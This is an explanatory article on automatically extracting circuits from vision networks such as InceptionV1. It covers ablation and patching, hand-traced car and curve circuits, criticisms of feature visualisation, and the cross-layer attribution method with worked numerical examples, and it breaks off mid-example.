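# Automatically extracting circuits from vision models: tracing functional connectivity from a few concept examples

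## What a circuit in a vision network is

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input and outputs something, most often a label. It consists of layers of simple components, and training determines what each component responds to. A circuit is a part of the network that performs one identifiable task, such as recognising cars. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers found early circuits in vision networks by inspecting components one at a time. Newer methods automate much of the search. A researcher supplies a few images that share a concept, and the method traces which components in each layer depend on which components in the layer before. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, cross-layer attribution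 (CLA).

### Layers, units and activation maps

Many vision networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a bank of filters, which are small grids of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each filter slides across the image, and at every position the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. In an example from CS231n, Stanford's computer vision course, a 5-by-5 filter that covers three colour channels has 75 weights. It fits into a 32-by-32 image at 28 × 28 positions, so it produces a 28-by-28 grid, its activation map, in which large values mark where the image matches the filter's pattern. Six filters give six maps. Using the same filter at every position greatly reduces the number of weights needed. A component with its own connection to every pixel of a 200-by-200 colour image would need 120,000, according to Stanford's *Convolutional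 Neural Networks*.

A unit is one channel of such a layer, meaning one filter and the map it produces. Many papers call it a neuron. Above the first layer, each filter slides over the stack of maps from the layer below, so each unit has a small grid of weights for every unit in that layer. The layer sums the weighted inputs and then usually replaces negative results with zero.

InceptionV1, the convolutional network used in much of the early circuit research, sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units in the network's earlier layers that respond to curves, and deeper units that respond to dog heads or cars. Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. One responds to cat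 faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic units make connections hard to interpret, because if two linked units have five meanings each, the single link between them stands for 25 possible relations.

A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of square patches, much as a language model processes a sequence of words (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) gives sizes of 224 by 224 pixels for the image and 16 by 16 for each patch, which makes 196 patches. For each patch, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers instead of replacing them. Attention heads carry information from one patch's stream to another's. Feed-forward blocks transform each patch's numbers separately, and a unit in a transformer is one hidden dimension of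 such a block. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) uses "neuron" in much the same way, for a channel in a convolutional network or a hidden dimension in a transformer.

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, scores how well an image matches a piece of text. One part of it turns the image into a list of numbers, another part does the same for the text, and the dot product of the two lists is the score. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so to classify a photograph, a user writes several captions ("a red traffic light", "a green traffic light") and picks the one that scores highest.

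### Nodes, edges and subgraphs

All these designs can be described as a computational graph, with a node for each component and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. Researchers choose what counts as a component, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists neurons, attention heads and convolution filters among the possible nodes. A circuit is a subgraph whose components are thought to drive the model's behaviour on some task. Selecting a subgraph is easy, so most of the work goes into showing that it does drive that behaviour.

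Researchers specify a circuit by either its nodes or its edges. CLA keeps a set number of units in each layer, called the circuit width, or *k*. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a circuit as a set of edges. The choice matters for polysemantic units, because deleting a unit removes all its contributions, whereas deleting an edge removes only one.

### Gradient, ablation and patching in a network of three units

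Suppose that one layer contains a wheel unit and a window unit, and that the next layer contains a car unit which receives both:

car = max(0, wheel + window − 1)

Each of the two earlier units has activation 1 when its part is in the picture and 0 otherwise. Three photographs then give these values:

| Photograph | Wheel | Window | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
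| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. On the car photograph, lowering the wheel unit's activation by 0.1 lowers the car unit's by 0.1, so the gradient is 1. On the empty road, the sum is well below the threshold, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is 0. Gradients take little compute, because a single backward pass through a network gives the gradient of one chosen number with respect to every earlier activation. However, they describe only the effects of small changes.

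Ablation makes a large change by setting an activation to a fixed value, most simply zero, and then running the rest of the network. On the car photograph, ablating either the wheel unit or the window unit takes the car unit to 0. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, since later components may rely on a unit's usual level of activity. They got noisy results from zero ablation and preferred mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average over some set of inputs.

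Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. For example, a researcher can store the network's activations on the bicycle, then run it on the car photograph and overwrite the wheel unit with its bicycle value. The car unit doesn't change, because the bicycle has wheels too. Overwriting the window unit instead reduces the car unit to 0. So ablation identifies whatever the car unit depends on, while patching from the bicycle identifies only what distinguishes a car from a bicycle. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching because the choice of second input lets a researcher pick which property to vary and hold the others fixed. However, patching misses components that have the same activation on both inputs.

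### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. The wheel and window units both pass this test on the car photograph. A component is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything else is missing. This is tested by starting from the empty road and inserting activations from the car photograph. Inserting only the wheel value or only the window value leaves the car unit at 0, but inserting both raises it to 1, so each unit is necessary but only the pair is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda call this arrangement an AND gate.

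If the rule is instead car = min(1, wheel + window), every test gives the opposite result. Either part is now enough to activate the car unit fully, as in an OR gate. Ablating one unit leaves the car unit at 1, so neither is necessary, and either value alone restores the behaviour on the empty road. The gradient on the car photograph is 0 because the car unit is already at its maximum. Someone who tested the units one at a time by ablation or gradient would conclude that neither matters.

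Trained networks contain such redundancy. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified the attention heads that copy the right name to the output and disabled all of them at once. The gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning (2026)* likewise describes a mechanism in which no single component of the main types is necessary in the intact model.

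This is why researchers test whole circuits as well as single components. A circuit is sufficient, or faithful, if the model still performs the task when researchers corrupt everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness comes in degrees. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's margin. They count any difference from the full model's performance against a circuit, whether higher or lower, while Żukowska and colleagues require only that performance drop by no more than a small tolerance. A circuit that does better than the full model would therefore pass Żukowska and colleagues' test. One set of 189 heads in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, for example, scores 0.89 on a task where the full model scores 0.55.

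Testing whether a circuit is necessary requires a control, because removing enough of any network will break it. *Circuit Condensation (2026)* includes one for the same name-completion task. Removing the circuit lowered median accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, about the level of guessing between two names, while removing an equal number of random edges left it at 0.98.

Sufficiency does not imply necessity for whole circuits either. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, joined by an OR. A search that finds only one of them has found a faithful circuit but missed half the mechanism. They therefore also require completeness, meaning that the circuit and the full model should still behave alike after the same components are deleted from both. The single circuit fails this test because deleting all its components leaves nothing of it, while the full model still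 works through the other circuit. Wang and colleagues' own circuit failed the hardest form of the test, in which a search for damaging deletions found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 87% of the original margin.

Wang and colleagues also require minimality, meaning that a circuit should contain no irrelevant components. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes a complete circuit as both necessary and sufficient, and treats minimality as independent of either property. Kwon and colleagues instead call a circuit complete when all its nodes are necessary, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues mean by minimal.

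Even a clean ablation result supports a narrower claim than the phrase "the car circuit" suggests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ablation establishes only the effect of that ablation on the inputs tested. Other subgraphs might pass the same test, and the ablation might have a different effect on other inputs.

### Structural and functional connectivity

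There are two ways to measure how strongly two units are connected. Structural connectivity depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every image. In a convolutional network, the link between two units is a small grid of weights, such as 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. Functional connectivity is how strongly one unit's activation depends on another's over a given set of images.

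Structural and functional connectivity can differ. If the small network also had a taillight unit with a weight of 3 into the car unit, that link would be the strongest structurally. But if every photograph in the set shows a car from the front, the taillight unit stays at 0 and ablating it changes nothing. On those images, the car unit depends on wheels and windows. A researcher who wants to know how a network recognises the cars in a particular set of photographs therefore has reason to measure this dependence directly.

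The term "functional connectivity" comes from neuroscience, where it means statistical association between the activities of different neurons or regions. *Time domain measures of inter-channel EEG correlations* quotes the neuroscientist Karl Friston's definition, "temporal correlations between spatially remote neurophysiological events". A wiring diagram has proved a poor guide to behaviour. Colombo and Weinberger (2017) recount in *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling* that biologists have long had the complete diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and more than 7,000 connections, but still can hardly predict what the worm will do. Functional connectivity changes with what a person is looking at. In *Decoding Functional Networks for Visual Categories via GNNs*, Karmi, Avidan and Riklin Raviv (2026) could tell from it, as measured in brain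 scans, whether people were viewing sports, food or vehicles.

Correlation has no direction, and two units can be correlated without either influencing the other. Two units that both respond to roads, for example, will rise and fall together even if no edge joins them. Neuroscientists use a separate term, effective connectivity, for the influence of one element on another. One way to measure it is to perturb a neuron and record what changes in the others, which is essentially what ablation and patching do with units in a network. What Rajaram and colleagues call functional connectivity runs from a unit to the units it affects in the next layer, so it is closer to what neuroscientists call effective connectivity.

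### Two definitions of a circuit

Papers use "circuit" for two different objects. For Wang and colleagues, a circuit is the subgraph responsible for some behaviour observable in the model's output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives the strict version, common in work on language models, in which a circuit is the smallest subgraph from the inputs to the logits that is faithful to the whole model's behaviour on a task. Żukowska and colleagues apply this definition to vision models, where a circuit for "zebra" is a set of edges that preserves accuracy on pictures of zebras.

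Rajaram and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph that turns features of the input into an intermediate representation that later affects the output. A circuit need not account for most of any output. In the small network above, the wheel, window and car units form a circuit regardless of how the layers above them use the car unit's activation.

This difference determines which concepts a researcher can study. ImageNet has no "car" class, but it has classes for cab, minivan, pickup and sports car. A search that starts from the output has to pick a logit or a contrast between logits. A unit that raises all four of these logits equally contributes nothing to the contrast between minivan and pickup, even if it is central to recognising cars. Under the definition of Rajaram and colleagues, the researcher can collect photographs from all four classes and trace the computation they share. This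 definition helps even more with CLIP, which has no logits until someone writes captions. CLIP's inner layers may represent the presence of text in a picture even if none of the captions mentions it.

The definitions also call for different tests. One can test a zebra circuit by running it alone and counting how many zebras the model still recognises. That test doesn't suit a car circuit, which cannot identify a minivan by itself. Instead, one can test whether the car circuit is necessary by removing it and checking that the model fails on classes that depend on cars but succeeds on the rest. A drawback of not defining the circuit by an output is that the example images alone determine what the concept is. If every car in them is on a road, the method may well return road units too.

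Even specialists can easily confuse the two definitions. Kwon and colleagues describe CLA as capturing how neurons interact in the model's final decision, and count its focus on class-relevant relationships as a limitation. But CLA scores each layer only against the next and does not use the logits.

### The questions circuits are meant to answer

Studying units one at a time can reveal that a network has a wheel unit and a car unit, but not whether the network uses wheels to recognise cars or the two units merely respond to the same photographs. The first question Rajaram and colleagues say circuits should settle is whether one feature is used to compute another. Interventions can answer it. If ablating the wheel unit lowers the car unit's activation on pictures of cars, the car unit depends on the wheel unit for those pictures. A related question is whether two features share a backbone,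 for instance whether "minivan" and "pickup" rely on the same car units a few layers down. Overlap between their circuits would suggest that they do, and removing the shared units should then harm both.

The most important practical question is whether a prediction relies on a spurious cue, a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. Rajaram and colleagues cite a classifier that labelled skin images containing rulers as malignant, and another that mistook huskies for wolves because of snow in the background. A proposed circuit from snow to the wolf prediction can be tested by disabling the snow units and checking whether the network then labels the husky correctly. Finding a unit that responds to snow would not be enough, since a network can represent snow without using it to identify animals.

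## Finding a circuit by hand, one unit at a time

Studying a circuit by hand has two stages, as Olah explained in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020). A researcher first works out what the units respond to and then works out the weights that connect them. The units come first because a weight between two numbered units means little until the researcher knows what both detect. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the weights to a program's compiled assembly instructions, which determine everything the program does but are very hard to read.

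### The car detector in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues found a car detector in mixed4c, a layer past the middle of InceptionV1, and traced how the network builds it. This kind of work starts by asking what activates a single unit. One way to find out is feature visualisation. The researcher starts with an image of random noise, computes how each pixel affects the unit's activation, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. Repeating this many times produces a synthetic picture that activates the unit very strongly. Researchers usually add constraints to the optimisation, which also influence what the picture shows.

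Researchers also run the network on a large set of photographs and look at the ones that activate the unit most, which are called dataset examples. Photographs contain things that merely accompany whatever the unit detects, so the top images for a unit that detects dogs' eyes will show whole dog faces. Everything in a synthetic picture is there because it raised the unit's activation, but the picture shows only an extreme case. Photographs also show how the unit behaves on ordinary input and whether it responds to something unrelated. If both kinds of image show cars, the researchers name the unit "car".

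The next step is to pick the units one layer back, in mixed4b, that have the largest weights into the car unit. Rajaram and colleagues report that the top three detect windows, wheels and car bodies.

The researcher can now read the weights. Each of the three units is linked to the car unit by a grid of weights. Activity at a position with a positive weight raises the car unit's activation, and activity at a position with a negative weight lowers it. The car unit responds to windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom. So the weights encode how the parts of a car fit together, and the same parts in the wrong arrangement would activate the unit less.

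Many units in InceptionV1 receive their input through two convolutions in a row, the first of which condenses the layer below into fewer channels. To read these weights as a single grid, Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets together. This is a simplification, because it ignores the step between the convolutions that replaces negative values with zero.

Olah and colleagues also looked at what happens to the car unit's output. They found that the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than giving it a unit of its own. They call this superposition and suggest that it saves units, since later layers can still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

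A few circuits found by hand are longer. One for dog heads spans four layers. Its separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other, then converge on units that respond to a head facing either way.

### Ten curve detectors

The most thorough study by hand is *Curve Detectors*, in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten units in mixed3b, an earlier layer. Each unit responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation. They chose curves partly because researchers disagreed about whether units detect meaningful features at all. Curves are much simpler than cars and easy to draw artificially, and the units are close enough to the input that one can follow every connection back to the pixels.

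Feature visualisation always produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded the optimisation for variety. For dataset examples, they focused on one unit, 3b:379. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each activated the unit. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves.

Weak activations are far more common, though, and many came from images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed much of the rest to labelling errors. After looking at so many curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. To check the "unrelated" images, the researchers multiplied the activations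 in the previous layer by their weights into 3b:379 and displayed the result with feature visualisation, which revealed subtle curves in many of them. This check is therefore not independent of feature visualisation, but it does guard against judging a unit by its top photographs alone. Many of this unit's top images are clocks, so someone looking only at the photographs might have named it a clock detector.

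The researchers also tested the units on images they controlled. Rotating a photograph of a curve made one unit become inactive as the unit for the next orientation became active. Simple drawings of curves raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average, and colour and brightness made little difference. Angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded them off. One flaw was that barely visible changes to a drawing's orientation or curvature could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations.

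The remaining evidence comes from the weights. Units in the previous layer, mixed3a, detect curves more crudely. The positive weights between an early curve unit and a later one with the same orientation form a curve. At each point along its preferred curve, the later unit is excited by a small piece of curve running in the right direction. Early units with the opposite orientation inhibit it at the same points. In the layers above, units that take input from these curve units detect things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.

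*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traced curve detectors back to edge filters. The edge filters feed line detectors, which help to build early curve detectors, and lines and early curves together build the final ones. The researchers then wrote a curve detector based on this account, setting about 50,000 weights by hand instead of copying them from the network. Their version responded to drawn curves much as the original did across a range of sizes and orientations, although it handled colour and texture less well. This was feasible because the network uses rotated copies of one design, so explaining one copy explains the others.

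This is strong evidence because the handmade weights would probably not have detected curves if the account had been wrong. It also shows the main attraction of studying circuits by hand, which is that it can produce an algorithm a person can read, check and rebuild. As Olah and colleagues point out, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. The reconstruction doesn't prove that the original units do nothing else, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

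Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve units but spent months. They argue that this overstates the effort usually needed, because they had understood the basics at first glance and most units need no more than that. But months of inspection still missed some curve detectors. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find ones that can't be found by inspecting single units.

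A first impression of a unit can also be wrong. A unit in the next layer, 4a:406, at first looked like a curve detector with puzzling responses at two other angles. Its dataset examples showed the rims of tilted cups and pans. Cammarata and colleagues preferred to call it a tilted-circle detector, but admitted this was a judgement call.

### How reliable feature visualisations are

Judging units by eye works only if people can tell from the pictures what a unit responds to, and several experiments have tested this. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time when the example pictures were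 synthetic and 92% of the time when they were ordinary photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

That result did not address supporters' main argument for feature visualisation, which is that it isolates causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, a study they said was prompted by comments from Olah and others. Participants saw nine example pictures for a unit, then two copies of a photograph that activates it. A grey or coloured square covered a different part of each copy, and participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more. The researchers had placed one square where it would reduce the activation most and the other where it would reduce it least.

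| Example pictures | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs, or other alternatives | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The first two authors took the test as experts and did about as well as the online participants. Synthetic pictures had no detectable advantage over photographs, and neither helped much. This is a problem for naming units by eye, because a name like "wheel detector" implies that covering the wheel will affect the unit more than covering something else. But accuracy varied between units, and researchers working by hand can choose the clearer ones.

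Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raised a different worry, that a visualisation may have nothing to do with how a network processes real images. They first showed that this is possible by building networks with misleading visualisations. In one, they added a small component that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic picture. It passes on the activation of a feather unit for photographs and of a doughnut unit for synthetic pictures, so the resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows doughnuts. Doing this throughout InceptionV1's last layer lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another technique, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a different network nearly identical visualisations without changing its accuracy.

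A network is unlikely to be altered this way by accident, so they also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They used its last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Throughout the first two-thirds of the network, its activations differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of pizza or aeroplanes did. They became more similar only in the last third. The test covered only last-layer units, so it doesn't directly show that visualisations of units in early layers, such as curve detectors, have the same problem.

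They also proved a limit on what a visualisation can guarantee. Let *f*(*x*) be a unit's activation on image *x*, and suppose that feature visualisation works perfectly, finding the images with the highest and lowest activations, *f*<sub>max</sub> and *f*<sub>min</sub>. Someone who always guesses the midpoint between these values will never be wrong by more than half the range:

|*f*(*x*) − (*f*<sub>max</sub> + *f*<sub>min</sub>)/2| ≤ (*f*<sub>max</sub> − *f*<sub>min</sub>)/2

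According to the theorem, no method of predicting the unit's activation from the two images can guarantee an error below half its range if all one knows is that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any unit and any method, there is another possible unit with the same two images and the same extreme values for which the method is wrong by at least that much on some input. A better guarantee requires strong extra knowledge, such as a tight limit on how fast the activation can change between similar images. The theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how often visualisations mislead people about the units that training actually produces.

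Supporters had set out their main defence before these experiments. Olah and colleagues recommend using visualisations to establish what causes a unit to activate, and dataset examples to check how it behaves in practice. Cammarata and colleagues likewise warned that a unit might behave quite differently at moderate activations than at extreme ones, and wrote that there is "no substitute" for looking at its responses to real images. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis, and always alongside other evidence, though they note that someone can manipulate dataset examples too. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is harsher, listing feature visualisation among projects that caused excitement but have not stood the test of time.

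The objections weaken the case for the car circuit much more than the case for the curve detectors. Drawn curves, rotated photographs and a working reconstruction also support the curve detectors, so that case would hold without any synthetic pictures. The evidence for the car circuit is mainly what its units appear to show and the weights between them.

### Naming units automatically

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested nine models with human participants and found none whose units were easier to interpret than those of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an older network. Units in the most recent models seemed harder to interpret.

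Researchers have therefore tried to automate the naming. Network Dissection, from 2017, uses images in which people have outlined and labelled objects, parts, materials and colours. It marks the areas where a unit is most active, measures their overlap with each labelled area, and names the unit after the best match. This makes the naming objective, but limits the names to the labels people used. Olah and colleagues found units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. They had not expected such a feature, and a list of everyday concepts would probably not include it.

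Later systems loosened this restriction. MILAN (2022) writes a short phrase about the image regions that activate a unit, favouring descriptions specific to those regions over ones that would fit almost any image. CLIP-Dissect (2022) needs no outlined objects. It uses CLIP to score how well each image in a set matches each of many words, then gives a unit the word whose scores best follow the unit's activations on those images. MAIA (2024), an agent built on a vision-language model, automates more of the investigation. It can look up the images that most activate a unit, form a hypothesis, generate or edit pictures to test it, and revise it based on the unit's response.

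Neuroscientists now use a similar approach for real neurons. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Tolias, Sanborn and Karantzas (2026) combined image generators with "digital twins" of neurons in macaque visual cortex to describe in words what activates and suppresses each neuron. They then generated new images from the descriptions. In V4, an area in the middle of the visual system, images based on the activating descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. This is a stricter test than checking whether a description fits the images that activate the neuron most, because images generated from a description of the wrong feature would fail to activate the neuron.

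### From named units to connections

Even a perfect catalogue of this kind would not show which units feed which. Two successive layers of 500 units each have 250,000 possible connections, and the names only hint at which ones matter. Names can also hide a connection. In the layer after the car detector, the car feature is spread over units that mainly respond to dogs. A catalogue would probably label these units "dog", so someone following the names would lose track of the car feature.

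People who trace circuits by hand usually follow the largest weights. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) question this choice in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. The diagram of the car circuit shows only three of the connections into the car unit, and they ask what justifies selecting those three and how closely the unit would match its original activations with only those inputs. A large weight may come from an inactive unit, like the taillight unit in the earlier example, and many small weights can add up to a large effect.

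Their own experiments suggest that weights are a poor guide to which connections matter. They removed connections from several convolutional networks and measured how well selected units kept their original pattern of activation over 2,000 images. Keeping the connections with the largest weights preserved the pattern less well than keeping those with the highest gradient-based scores. Rajaram and colleagues likewise found that disabling units chosen by weight had a negligible effect on a network's predictions. The three units in the car circuit do seem to belong there, since CLA later picked out all three from photographs of cars. But it also found car-selective units that the original diagram omits.

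Hamblin and colleagues also object that the diagram stops too early. Explaining a car unit by a wheel unit leaves unexplained how the network detects wheels. Tracing further back by hand quickly becomes impractical. If each unit has three important inputs, and few are shared, going back five layers means inspecting and naming more than 300 units to explain one.

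## Cross-layer attribution: from example images to a circuit

Cross-layer attribution (CLA) finds connected units before a researcher examines them, the reverse of the order used when tracing circuits by hand, so the researcher only has to look at the few units it returns. Rajaram and colleagues first presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. The researcher supplies the example images, picks the layers to search and sets the circuit width, *k*. To trace the car circuit in InceptionV1, Rajaram and colleagues used 100 photographs, 25 from each of the four ImageNet classes of car, and kept five units in each of three successive layers, mixed4b to mixed4d.

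The method first gives every pair of units in successive layers an attribution score, which estimates how much the later unit depends on the earlier one for the example images. It then uses these scores to choose a set of units in each layer with strong links to the sets in adjacent layers.

### Scoring a pair of units

Let *m* be a unit in one layer and *n* a unit in the next. Their score is

score(*m*, *n*) = average over the images of |*a<sub>m</sub>*| × ∂‖*A<sub>n</sub>*‖ / ∂*a<sub>m</sub>*

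Here *a<sub>m</sub>* is the activation of *m*, and *A<sub>n</sub>* is the activation map of *n*. The double bars stand for the norm, the square root of the sum of the map's squared values. The second factor is therefore the gradient of *n*'s overall response with respect to *m*'s activation.

The norm reduces a whole map to one number. If a map held only the values 3 and 4, its norm would be 5. Raising the 3 by 0.1 would increase the norm by about 0.06, and raising the 4 by 0.1 would increase it by about 0.08, so the places where *n* already responds strongly count for more. The norm does not depend on where those places are, which is useful when the cars appear in different parts of the photographs. But the score also loses the spatial detail that made the weights informative. A pair of scores can show that the car unit depends on windows and wheels, but not that the windows should be above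 the wheels.

The score multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient, which Rajaram and colleagues label "relevance" and "effect size" on a poster about the method. Suppose one unit has an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0.05. It responds strongly to the images, but the next unit barely depends on it, so its score is 0.4. Another unit has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 1.5, so it scores 3, and ranking the units by activation alone would put them in the wrong order.

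Ranking by gradient alone would fail too. The taillight unit from the earlier example has a gradient of 3 whenever the car unit is active, but its CLA score is 0 on photographs of cars from the front because its activation is 0. CLA measures functional rather than structural connectivity because its scores depend on each unit's activation in the example images.

Averaging over the images favours links that most of them use. In the small network from the first section, the wheel unit scores 1 on a photograph of a car and 0 on one of an empty road, so its average over three photographs of cars and one of an empty road would be 0.75.

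The formula treats *a<sub>m</sub>* as a single number, but a convolutional unit has an activation at every position of its map. Rajaram and colleagues do not specify in the paper how they combine the positions, and the choice can change the result. Suppose *m* has activations of 4 and 0 at two positions, where the gradients are 0 and 2. Multiplying position by position gives 0 at both, which is correct because *m* is active only where it doesn't affect *n*. Multiplying the average activation by the average gradient gives 2 × 1 = 2, which wrongly implies that *m* affects *n* on this image.

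Hamblin and colleagues specify that their version of the score multiplies at each position, takes the absolute value of each product and then averages. Dropping the signs also changes the result. For example, products of 3 and −2 average 0.5 with their signs and 2.5 without them.

### Why activation times gradient estimates the effect of ablation

Multiplying the two factors also has a mathematical justification. Write *f*(*a*) for the norm of *n*'s map as a function of *m*'s activation *a*, with every other unit in *m*'s layer held fixed. Ablating *m* would change the norm from *f*(*a*) to *f*(0). Without running the network again, one can estimate *f*(0) by following a straight line from the current point, using the gradient *f*′(*a*) as its slope:

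*f*(0) ≈ *f*(*a*) − *a* × *f*′(*a*)

The predicted fall is *a* × *f*′(*a*), which is CLA's score for one image. This is a first-order approximation, because it uses the slope and ignores any bend in the curve. It is exact if *f* is a straight line between 0 and *a*. CLA uses |*a*| instead of *a*, but the two are equal in InceptionV1, where activations are never negative. If *a* were negative, |*a*| would reverse the sign of the estimate.

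The idea of multiplying a value by its gradient to estimate its importance is older than circuit research. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) described gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output changes when an input is set to zero. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) multiplied activations by the gradient of the network's training error to decide which activation maps could be removed with the least harm. Hamblin and colleagues replaced the training error with the activation of one chosen unit and scored everything that leads into it, whereas CLA has no single target.

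### Assembling the circuit

Once the scores are ready, the method no longer needs the images or the network. It chooses the units as follows:

1. For each unit in the first layer, add up its scores to every unit in the second layer. Keep the *k* units with the highest totals. This is the initial guess.
2. In the second layer, keep the *k* units with the highest total score from the units kept in the first. Continue in the same way to the last layer.
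3. Sweep backward. From the second-to-last layer to the first, choose each layer's *k* units again, this time by their total score to the units kept in the following layer.
4. Sweep forward. From the second layer to the last, choose each layer's *k* units again by their total score from the units kept in the preceding layer.
5. Repeat the two sweeps until a full round changes nothing.

The sweeps refine the initial guess, which is crude because it counts a unit's links to the entire next layer, most of whose units may be unrelated to the concept. A backward sweep can replace a first-layer unit that has many links but few to the units the method has since chosen.

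An example with three layers, three units in each and *k* = 1 shows how this works and how it can go wrong. The scores from layer A to layer B are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| A2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The scores from layer B to layer C are:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| B2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

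A1 has the highest total, so it is the initial guess. Its strongest link goes to B2, with a score of 4, and B2's strongest link goes to C2, with a score of 2. The backward sweep starts from C2. B2 has the highest score to C2, and A1 has the highest score to B2, so nothing changes. The forward sweep also changes nothing, so the search stops at A1–B2–C2 with a total score of 6.

A2–B1–C1 has a total of 13. The search misses it because the initial guess includes A1, which has three moderate links, rather than A2, which has one strong link. No single replacement then improves the total. Replacing A1 with A2 lowers it to 2, B2 with B1 to 4, and C2 with C1 to 5. The search has reached a local optimum, a solution that only several simultaneous changes can improve.

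With one unit per layer, the best circuit is easy to find by adding each layer B unit's highest score from A and its highest score to C. The sums are 13 for B1, 6 for B2 and 4 for B3, so the best circuit goes through B1. This method is impractical for wider circuits, because a layer of 500 units contains about 255 billion sets of five. A partial remedy that needs little compute would be to run the search from several initial guesses and keep the result with the highest total. Starting from A2, the same sweeps find A2–B1–C1 immediately and stay there.

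### Whether the sweeps must end

The procedure stops only when a round changes nothing. This is guaranteed to happen for two layers if there are no ties. With two layers, each has only one neighbour, so every new choice either raises the total score or leaves it unchanged, and the number of possible circuits is finite.

With three or more layers, the answer depends on whether one follows Rajaram and colleagues' text or their pseudocode. The text describes choosing units by their scores to the circuit's units in both neighbouring layers, but the pseudocode uses only one neighbouring layer at a time, the following layer in a backward sweep and the preceding layer in a forward sweep. A unit in a middle layer can therefore be chosen for its link to one neighbouring layer while having almost no link to the other, and the total can fall.

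One can construct scores for which the version in the pseudocode never stops. In the next table, layer A has two units, layer B has four and layer C has two. Each column lists the scores of one unit in layer B, from the units in A and to the units in C.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| From A2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| To C1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| To C2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

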